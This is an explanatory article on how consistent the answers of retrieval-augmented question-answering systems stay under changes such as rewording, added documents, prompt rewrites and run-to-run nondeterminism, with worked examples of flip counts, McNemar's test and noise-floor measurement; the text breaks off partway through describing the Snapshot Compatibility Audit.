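# Consistency of Answers in Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering When Inputs Change

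## How these systems answer questions, and what consistency means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents for each question and gives them to a language model to help it answer. Without these documents, the model relies on knowledge from its training, which stops at some date, contains nothing from a company's private files, and has gaps that the model may fill with made-up information. Retrieving documents helps with these problems, and organisations in finance, healthcare, law and retail now use RAG to answer questions from customers and staff.

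A RAG system has two main components. The retriever selects and ranks documents for a question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer from the question and those documents. A change in either component can change the answer. Consistency is how much answers to the same question agree across repeated runs or controlled changes to the input (perturbations), whether or not they are correct.

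### From a customer's question to an answer

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives an example of two questions that ask for the same thing. One asks how to close a savings account, and the other asks which steps are needed to "shut down" the account. Suppose a customer types the first question into a bank's support chat. The bank's help centre has a few hundred articles, and one of them explains the procedure and says that closure takes 30 days.

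Before the customer asks anything, software cuts each article into chunks, short passages that the system can retrieve separately. A chunk is often a hundred or a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Cutting can make an answer impossible to retrieve. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) cut 20,958 passages from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia text, into chunks that did not overlap, and discarded the very short leftovers. Muthyam then checked whether the answers to 500 test questions still appeared in any chunk. With 80-token chunks, 23 questions no longer had an answer that any retriever could find, compared with 3 questions with 140-token chunks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at natural boundaries and letting neighbouring chunks overlap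 a little, which should reduce the loss. Still, if the bank changes its chunk size, the customer may get a different answer even though nobody edited an article.

The chunks then go into an index, for which there are two common designs. A keyword index usually ranks chunks with BM25, a formula that adds up a score for every word of the question that a chunk contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long chunks have their scores reduced. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever then returns the chunks whose lists are closest to that of the question. If the article our customer needs only uses the word "closing", "shut down" adds nothing to its BM25 score, which then depends on "savings" and "account",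 words that appear all over a bank's help centre. Dense retrieval should match the two phrasings, but it is less reliable for form numbers and error codes, which require an exact match.

Customers' wording also drifts over time. *AvalancheBench* (2026) simulates a software company with a support knowledge base. Its customers who are stuck in a login loop write about "SMS fallback" before a product release and a "backup code loop" after it, although the fault is the same. The knowledge base also holds outdated and conflicting versions of the same guidance, as real ones tend to.

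Adding documents to the index can worsen answers even when the documents that contain the answers are still there. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept 500 questions fixed, along with the documents that answer them and a set of misleading near-matches, and added unrelated background documents until the collection had grown from 1,144 to 511,959. The BM25 system's score, which combines correctness with completeness, fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and the dense system's fell from 58.1 to 29.9. The generator stayed the same and always received five chunks, so the added documents lowered the scores by competing for those five places. The documents belong to a fictional company and the embedding model was small, so it is risky to conclude from this test that BM25 generally beats dense retrieval.

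Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the lists. Some then rerank the best candidates with a cross-encoder, which *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) describes as a model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores the chunk's relevance. Reading the two together gives a finer ranking than dense retrieval, which compares embeddings computed separately, but it takes more computing, so it suits a short list. When an operator updates the embedding model or the reranker, the top chunks and their order change, but the chat window looks the same.

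Next, the system puts the top *k* chunks into the prompt with the question and some instructions. The number *k* is the retrieval depth. Finding the right chunk more often does not always produce better answers. When Muthyam raised *k* from 3 to 5, the share of questions for which the retriever found the right source passage rose from 77.8% to 83.4%, but the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model with a 512-token input limit, and the longer prompts ran close to that limit. A current model would probably handle five chunks much better. An operator can change the retrieval depth, the chunk order and the wording of the instructions without telling anyone.

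The last step is generation, in which the model produces its answer token by token. Unless the operator sets it to always take the most probable token, it picks at random from the likely ones, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Some variation can remain even with random selection turned off. If the bank rents its model from a provider, the provider may also replace the model version without changing the product name.

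A knowledge graph can replace the store of text chunks. Its nodes are things, such as products and past support issues, and its links are the relations between them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (2024) argues that treating old support tickets as plain text loses the structure inside each issue and the connections between issues. Building the graph can take a lot of computation, because several methods run a language model over every chunk to extract the entities and relations. One such method, LightRAG, could not finish processing a collection of 2,826 documents with the computing resources that Wang and colleagues allowed. In such systems, replacing the extraction model can also change answers.

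### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Accuracy compares answers with the truth. If the bank asks its system 100 questions and 80 answers are right, accuracy is 80%. Consistency compares answers with each other. For *n* answers to one question, a common definition is the average agreement over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

Here sim is 1 if two answers agree, 0 if they do not, or some value in between. Suppose the system receives the customer's question in five wordings and answers "30 days" four times and "90 days" once. Four of the five answers are right, but only 6 of the 10 pairs of answers agree, so *C* is 0.6.

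Now suppose the bank has shortened the period to 14 days but forgotten to delete the old article. All five wordings retrieve that article and get the answer "30 days", so consistency is perfect but accuracy is zero. This is arguably worse for the customer than inconsistent answers, because asking again is a natural way to check an answer and here it would only confirm the mistake.

Long answers can differ from one another and still be correct. One wording of the question retrieves instructions for closing the account in the app, the other retrieves instructions for doing it at a branch, and both are right. This can hardly happen with short factual answers, because a system that answers every wording correctly must give the same answer each time. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* makes this point and adds that variation between correct long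 answers is acceptable in many uses, but that a bank or a hospital may need everyone to receive the same information. The bank has to decide whether it needs this before it counts the two answers as a fault.

Retrieval robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its correct answers when retrieval is added or its results vary. For example, a system is not robust if it correctly answers "30 days" when given only the right article, but switches to "90 days" when an article about closing a credit card is added to the prompt. A system that switches from one wrong answer to another is inconsistent, but this is not a failure of robustness because its first answer was already wrong.

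### Deciding whether two answers agree

Measuring consistency requires a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same, and the choice of rule can reverse the result. The strictest rule is exact match, in which software lower-cases both answers, strips punctuation and articles, and checks whether the remaining strings are identical. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports lower scores under exact match than under a language-model grader because exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words.

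Token F1 gives partial credit. Let *P* be the share of the first answer's tokens that also occur in the second, and *R* the share of the second's that occur in the first. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Any human reader would say that "Sweden" and "The country is Sweden", a pair from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), agree. Exact match counts them as different, and token F1 gives 0.40, or 0.50 if the software drops "the" first. The effect also shows up in averages over a whole test. In the same work, changing only the instruction on how to answer, with the model fixed, moved average F1 against the reference answers from 18.7% to 52.9%. The paper attributes the entire difference to wordiness. A tester who relied on that score would report a large change in the system even though the facts in its answers had hardly changed.

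Token F1 can also give contradictory answers a high score. "The account closes within 30 days" and "The account closes within 90 days" share four of their five tokens once "the" is removed, so their F1 is 0.80. That is higher than the Sweden pair's score, so no cut-off can accept the Sweden pair and reject this one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) used token F1 to decide whether two answers were equivalent and chose the cut-off that best matched a language-model judge, which was 0.50 for two families of models and 0.80 for a third. Both pairs count as agreeing at 0.50, but only the contradictory pair does at 0.80. In that study, token F1 worked almost as well as the judge on questions whose answers are short names, and did worse where answers varied in wording.

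Other text-overlap scores have the same weakness. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Embedding scores compare the lists of numbers described above. This handles synonyms, but two sentences that differ only in one number will usually still score as similar.

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or whether two answers say the same thing. There is little alternative to using one for long answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured consistency across rewordings of questions from ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions that call for about a paragraph. The same set of answers scored 8.6 out of 100 with BLEU and 62.8 with a judge that replied yes or no on whether two answers gave the same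 core information. The scores differed even on the short answers of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at 53.0 with BLEU and 77.8 with the judge.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared automatic scoring with human verdicts on short answers from four models. In the setting shown in most detail, LLM judges were among the best at matching the human verdicts, and exact match and BLEU with a cut-off of 0.6 were among the worst. ROUGE-L was good with a cut-off of 0.1 but mediocre with 0.3, so a badly chosen cut-off can make a usable measure less accurate. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed published work on uncertainty in generated text and found that only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic scoring had checked it against human judgments. The human annotators in their own study sometimes disagreed with each other, most often on ambiguous questions.

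Ilia and Aziz tested whether answers were correct, which is slightly different from testing whether two answers agree, and they left out long answers. A bank that wants to compare paragraphs of instructions should therefore have people label a sample of its own pairs. About a hundred labelled answers per setting were enough for Ilia and Aziz to tell good scoring methods from bad ones. The size of the judge may matter less than expected. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found an average difference of 1.4% in judgement accuracy between a small judge and one roughly sixty times larger. The small judge more often rejected unusual rewordings of a correct answer, which would make consistent answers look inconsistent. Cost also matters because the number of pairs grows quickly, with sixteen answers to one question making 120 pairs.

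### Changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not

A consistency score is meaningful only if the answer should have stayed the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language systems that borrows from software testing the distinction between changes that should affect the output and changes that should not. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether the tweet counts as a complaint, yet Google's commercial service failed this test 20.8% of the time. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, if two questions about the population of England are duplicates, replacing England with Turkey in one of them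 should lead the system to stop classifying them as duplicates.

For the bank, a new wording of the question or a new order of the same chunks belongs with the invariance tests. Editing the article so that the period becomes 14 days calls for a directional test, and there an answer that stays at "30 days" is the failure, even though a consistency score would record it as perfect agreement. (Where two articles conflict, the tester first has to settle what a good answer would be.)

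Both kinds of test compare the system's outputs before and after a change, so they don't need a list of correct answers and are easy to run on real customer questions. But a system that uses the outdated article every time will pass an invariance test, so the bank still needs some questions with known answers. Somebody also has to check the perturbations, because a small edit can turn one question into another. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of asking whether John is a teacher and whether he is an accredited teacher.

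## Why average accuracy can hide changed answers

Suppose a bank has 1,000 test questions with known answers, and its system gets 700 of them right. The bank then rewrites the instructions in the prompt, asks the same questions again and gets 710 right answers. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 71%, but these percentages do not show whether the system still correctly answers the 700 questions it got right before. To find out, the bank has to compare the two sets of results question by question.

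### The outcome table

Every question belongs in one of four cells:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | *a* | *b* (negative flips) |
| **Wrong before** | *c* (positive flips) | *d* |

With *N* questions, accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*N* before the change and (*a* + *c*)/*N* after it. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta = \frac{a+c}{N}-\frac{a+b}{N}=\frac{c-b}{N}$$

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, so it doesn't show how many of either occurred.

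In the bank's test, *a* + *b* is 700 and *a* + *c* is 710, so there are exactly ten more positive flips than negative ones. Only 300 questions were wrong before the change, so there can be at most 300 positive flips and 290 negative ones. The change could have kept all 700 right answers and corrected ten wrong ones, or it could have made 290 right answers wrong and corrected all 300 wrong ones. The second case is very unlikely in practice, but the two accuracy figures are consistent with both.

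Here are two less extreme possibilities, as if the bank had tried two different rewrites of its instructions:

| | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 650 | 698 |
| Negative flips | 50 | 2 |
| Positive flips | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong both times | 240 | 288 |
| Accuracy before and after | 70%, 71% | 70%, 71% |
| Negative-flip rate | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The idea of a negative flip comes from work on replacing one model with a newer one. The negative-flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the 700 questions that were answered correctly before. If customers ask all the test questions equally often, Rewrite A gives a wrong answer to one in 14 of the customers who used to get a right one, and Rewrite B does so for one in 350.

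*Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) writes the same arithmetic with rates. If *A* is the accuracy before the change, *r* the share of wrong answers that become right, and *f* the negative-flip rate, then

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A f$$

For Rewrite A, this is 0.3 × 20% minus 0.7 × 7.1%, or about one percentage point. Negative flips also matter more as a system gets more accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time, breaking 1% of its right answers cancels the benefit of fixing 19% of its wrong ones.

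Real prompt changes can closely resemble Rewrite A. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models and compared the results on test questions GPT-5 had not seen. On 49 legal questions about hearsay, GPT-4o-mini had 8 positive flips (wrong to right) and 9 negative flips (right to wrong), so 17 answers flipped but the score fell by only one question. On 393 multiple-choice questions from six subjects, the same model had 31 positive and 23 negative flips. In five of the nine combinations of test and model, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. Some of these flips are probably run-to-run variation, which the comparison does not separate from the effect of the new prompts. Gains and losses can also offset each other when an operator gives the generator more documents.

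### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a difference in accuracy on the same questions could be due to chance. If the change had no effect on overall accuracy, each answer that flipped would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the same number of coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

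With *n* = *b* + *c* flips in total, the exact version is

$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{n}{x}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

Two of Rewrite B's 14 flips are negative. Fourteen coin tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes, and 106 of them have two heads or fewer. Doubling 106/16,384, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives 0.013. For Rewrite A, where 50 of the 110 flips are negative, the same calculation gives 0.39.

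The exact version is too cautious, however. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would report a difference in 9,595 scenarios where there was none. A test at the 5% level should do so up to 5% of the time. The exact version never went above 3.7%, which means that it also misses real differences more often than it needs to. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred:

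$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{n}{b}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

The mid-p test's false positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and the test was much better at finding real differences. If *b* and *c* are equal, the exact p-value is 1, and the tester subtracts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p value is 0.34 for Rewrite A and 0.007 for Rewrite B.

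The bank has good evidence that Rewrite B improved accuracy on questions like these, while Rewrite A's gain of ten could easily be luck. Rewrite A still changed the outcome of 110 questions. Its large p-value only means that the gains and losses were close to balanced. If 145 questions had flipped in each direction, the exact p-value would be 1, the highest possible value, even though 29% of all outcomes had changed. McNemar's test compares accuracy, so a tester who uses it to check consistency will pass very inconsistent systems.

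The test also excludes every question that did not flip. Twelve gains and two losses give the same p-value in a test of 1,000 questions as in a test of 100,000, where the net improvement would be only a hundredth of a percentage point. A small p-value therefore doesn't mean a large improvement. The test also weights gains and losses equally, so the bank has to decide separately whether 60 gains make up for 50 losses.

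When there are few flips, the test is unlikely to detect a difference. The exact version needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compared two models on questions with complete, incomplete, conflicting or no context, did not run the test where there were fewer than five flips. Running many tests, on the other hand, raises the chance of a false alarm. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared its best model with several others on 1,664 questions about patients, and adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

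### Two systems with 70% accuracy

Two systems can have the same average accuracy even if one is much less consistent. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. One system always gets the same 700 right and the other 300 wrong, while another has a 70% chance of getting each question right on each run. Both score about 70% in any run.

Now the bank asks every question twice and changes nothing in between. With the first system, a question that was right stays right and a question that was wrong stays wrong, so the two runs agree on correctness for 100% of questions. With the second, both answers are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the runs agree on only 58%. The outcome table would show about 210 negative flips and 210 positive ones, a negative-flip rate of 30%, even though the system is exactly the same. In general, if question *i*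 has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of a right answer, the expected agreement in correctness is

$$1-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The bank can find the 300 questions that the first system gets wrong, then add better articles or send customers who ask those questions to a person. It can't make such a list for the second system, because each question sometimes gets a wrong answer.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a test close to the first kind, in which language-model agents answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 in none. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports three runs each of two models diagnosing the causes of failures. The weaker model solved 32–36% of the cases in some runs but not others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger one. The share of cases solved at least once differed by only 2–7 percentage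 points between the models, so most of the stronger model's advantage came from repeating its successes. With the weaker model, one method scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, enough to change which method looked best.

This also affects the outcome table, which will have some questions in the wrong cell if it is built from one run before and one run after. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often that happens. They asked three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times each, and compared every pair of models on three sets of questions. They counted a question as reliably worse if its share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. In all nine comparisons, some questions got reliably better and others reliably worse. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, for example,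 average accuracy was 7.3 points higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%.

Xu and Wu then picked one run per question at random, as an ordinary test would. Across the nine comparisons, 202 results were reliably worse, but the single runs showed a negative flip for only 87 of them. The single runs also contained 88 other negative flips, 26 of them on questions where the two models performed practically the same. Negative flips from single runs are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for damage, but they are a poor guide to which questions are damaged. Xu and Wu chose question sets that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so an easier set would probably contain fewer reliable changes.

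### Why gains and losses tend to cancel

A change can fix about as many answers as it breaks partly because answers vary randomly between runs. If an unchanged system answers question *i* correctly with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then across two independent runs it is right then wrong with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), and wrong then right with the same probability. A change that leaves these probabilities as they were and only produces a new random set of answers will therefore cause equal numbers of gains and losses on average, whatever the system's accuracy.

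Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found another part of the explanation in compressed models. Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely. Accuracy on seven sets of questions moved by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the probabilities that the largest Llama 2 model gave to its first and second choices was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance can more easily reverse a narrow gap, so wrong answers change more often. One kind of compression changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

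These rates do not fully explain the balance between gains and losses. A wrong answer that changes at random has a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so gains would match losses only if the model started at about 47% accuracy. For gains to match losses in a more accurate model, wrong answers that change must land on the right option more often than chance. Dutta and colleagues report that they usually do, because the remaining options are not equally likely. A bank's chat has no answer options, so a wrong answer will rarely become right by luck. Gains there probably come mostly from questions the system could already answer some of the time.

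### Changes between two wrong answers

The outcome table records only whether an answer is right. Suppose the correct notice period is 14 days, and the system's answer changes from "30 days" to "90 days". The question stays in the wrong-wrong cell, although a customer who asked twice would notice the difference. It would also stay there if the answer changed from "30 days" to "I can't find this, please call us", which the bank still marks as wrong but is much less harmful.

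The table doesn't show how many wrong answers changed to different wrong answers, and there can be enough of these changes to alter a comparison. If all right answers to a question agree with each other, as they should when answers are short, Rewrite B's answer churn is at least 1.4%, from its 14 flips. It would be 30.2% if all 288 questions in its wrong-wrong cell also got a different wrong answer. For Rewrite A, the range is 11% to 35%. We therefore can't tell from the table which rewrite changed more answers, even though Rewrite A has nearly eight times as many flips.

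Dutta and colleagues left these changes out of their main counts, partly because two long answers almost never match word for word. Including them for multiple-choice questions raised the number of changed answers by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and by 43% on MMLU. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, also found that models sometimes changed their answers to questions they got wrong in every order. To find these changes, a tester has to save the answers as well as the marks.

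### Adding meaningless text to the prompt

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested how irrelevant text in a prompt affects answers. They made up 10,000 "words" from random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", strung them together into ten blocks of about 10,000 tokens each, and placed one block before each question. The blocks contain no facts or misleading claims, so a good system should answer as if they were not there.

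Zhang and colleagues used questions from two public multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two public open-ended sets, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. SimpleQA asks for short facts and is the closest of the four to what a RAG system usually does. They took 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other sets, and tested eight models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each block. Another model marked the answers.

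For question *i*, let *s<sub>i0</sub>* be the probability of a right answer without the added text and *s<sub>ij</sub>* the probability with block *j*. With *M* blocks, the change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

The average of Δ*<sub>i</sub>* over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability is the average of its size, ignoring the sign:

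$$\text{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If one question goes from 90% right to 50% and another from 30% to 70%, average accuracy does not change, but instability, the average size of the change in either direction, is 40 percentage points. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. Both measures are above zero even if the added text has no effect, because 20 runs give only an estimate of each probability, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the direction of change is ignored. Zhang and colleagues estimated this excess by comparing runs without the added text against each other, then subtracted it.

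These are the results on SimpleQA, in percent, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.5 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
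| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.1 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Mistral Large 3 is the clearest example of a hidden change. Its accuracy fell by less than two points, which a tester might well ignore, but the chance of a right answer fell by about 50 percentage points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. Across all four question sets, accuracy moved by 2.3 points or less in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6% on GPQA, but its accuracy there also rose by 8.5 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown a change.

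GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 78.0%, and the change was 0.0 because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The change in accuracy is the average gain minus the average loss, while instability before correction for chance is their sum. That sum was 6.5 percentage points, so gains and losses each averaged about 3.25 points per question. About a third of the sum was due to chance, which leaves a corrected instability of 4.3%. The most improved tenth and the most damaged tenth of questions accounted for 88.3% of the change on MMLU-Pro.

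A low instability score has to be read alongside accuracy. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on SimpleQA and one of the lowest instability scores, but half of its answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0%, but it answered 3.8% of questions correctly, so it had few correct answers that could become wrong.

A list of fragile questions collected from one model probably can't be reused for other models, because the questions that changed for one model were almost unrelated to those that changed for another. The average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. Two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise alone doesn't explain the lack of correlation between models. Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions would change. A model's uncertainty without the added text modestly predicted the size of the change, but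 not whether it would be a gain or a loss.

A help centre would not contain 10,000 tokens of random letters, and the experiment involved no retriever, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random vocabulary tokens, unrelated web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. All of these caused instability, especially the earlier questions and answers. The web pages are the most similar to irrelevant documents in a RAG prompt. The length of the added text mattered, but even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect.

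Letting the models reason first made their answers more stable. When GPT-4.1 was told to think step by step, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3% on MMLU-Pro and from 3.1% to 1.7% on SimpleQA. The drop on SimpleQA may have been smaller because thinking longer does not help much with recalling a fact. In one SimpleQA example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, then named Napoli when the meaningless text was added.

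Their instability measure can also hide changes because it averages over the ten blocks before ignoring the sign. Suppose a question is answered correctly half the time without the blocks, always with five of them, and never with the other five. Its Δ*<sub>i</sub>* would be zero. The measure also uses only right and wrong marks, so it cannot detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

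## Separating the effect of a change from run-to-run variation

Suppose the bank adds 200 articles to its help centre, asks its test questions again and finds that 20% of the answers are different. Some of those answers would have changed even without the new articles. The bank can find out how many by asking the questions twice while nothing changes. The share of answers that differ between those two runs is the noise floor. Excess churn is answer churn minus the noise floor, so if the noise floor is 12%, the new articles added about 8 percentage points of disagreement.

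### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

The best-known cause of run-to-run variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software running the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). An operator can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this makes only the sampling repeatable. Some services don't let operators set a seed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which used language models to find patient details in clinical notes, reports that results still varied across five trials at temperature zero through an Amazon interface with no seed setting.

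Rounding explains much of the variation at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds many rounded values for every token. To save time, servers process requests from several users in batches, and the software may add the values in a different order depending on the batch size. Each token's score therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

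Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the replies also differed later. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model.

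Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated batching from other causes by first running each text alone twice. The two runs never differed in their choice of token. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, a small model's top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Even one changed token can alter everything after it, and on a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the single and batched runs. The effect also depended on text length. In one test, batching changed the scores at about 55% of steps with 256-token texts but at none with 512-token texts, so a tester using only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that batching made no difference.

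Hardware also contributes to run-to-run variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, which take more memory and computing, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points respectively. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering generally varied more. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has the most effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and less effect on short answers because they contain fewer tokens.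 A bank that asks for a one-line answer without reasoning should therefore see less numerical variation.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt the fixed-order method. This method makes a model's output repeatable on one type of processor, but according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results can still differ between types. A bank that rents a model usually can't control the batches or the hardware, so it has to measure the variation.

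Total scores can hide this variation too. *MemCode* (2026) describes a system that retrieves from records of past conversations. Its developers tested it six times at temperature zero on 1,540 questions, and the number it answered correctly varied by only 13. It got 1,200 right in the first run and 1,199 in the second. But one category lost three right answers between those runs while two others gained one each, so at least five questions switched between right and wrong. The number could be much higher, since gains and losses within a category also cancel.

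Retrieval can also vary. Exact search compares a question with every chunk in the index, which is slow for a large collection. Production systems therefore use approximate search, which skips most of the chunks and may miss a relevant one (*RAG-Stack*, 2026). In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) tested whether approximate search makes results vary between runs by building several kinds of index five times each. All five builds of each kind returned the same documents in the same order, even with the collection split across four machines. However, Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds. Building some of these indexes involves random choices, so an operator who rebuilds one without fixing the seeds could get different results.

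Wang and Tallent did find changes when they added 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920. About 20% of the top 50 results for each question dropped out, and the rest kept their order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged index, so we'd expect roughly this much change if they were as relevant as the old ones. A tester should pause such updates while measuring the noise floor, or the measurement will include their effects.

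Retrieval varies more when a language model writes the searches. In an agentic RAG system, the model chooses the search terms and when to stop searching, and both can change from run to run. *MEME* (2026) compared four memory systems over five runs. The largest variation on any single task came from the system that let a model search repeatedly, although the test covered only ten sets of conversations.

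Scoring also adds noise. In *ScienceArena* (2026), six LLM judges each marked the same saved answers to science exams three times. Depending on the judge, 90% to 97% of items got the same mark all three times. If a tester uses the same judge to measure both the noise floor and the churn, the judge's random errors raise both numbers by a similar amount and mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other.

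### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) proposes the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, a way to measure excess churn. A snapshot is the system in one state, such as the bank's system before it adds the new articles. The tester asks each question twice in the old state *L* and twice in the new state *H*, which gives the answers *L<sub>a</sub>*, *L<sub>b</sub>*, *H<sub>a</sub>* and *H<sub>b</sub>*. Let *k* be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

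The tester first calculates how well each state agrees with itself on question *i*, and averages the two results:

$$w_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[k(L_a,L_b)+k(H_a,H_b)\right]$$

Next comes the agreement between states, averaged over all four ways of pairing an old answer with a new one:

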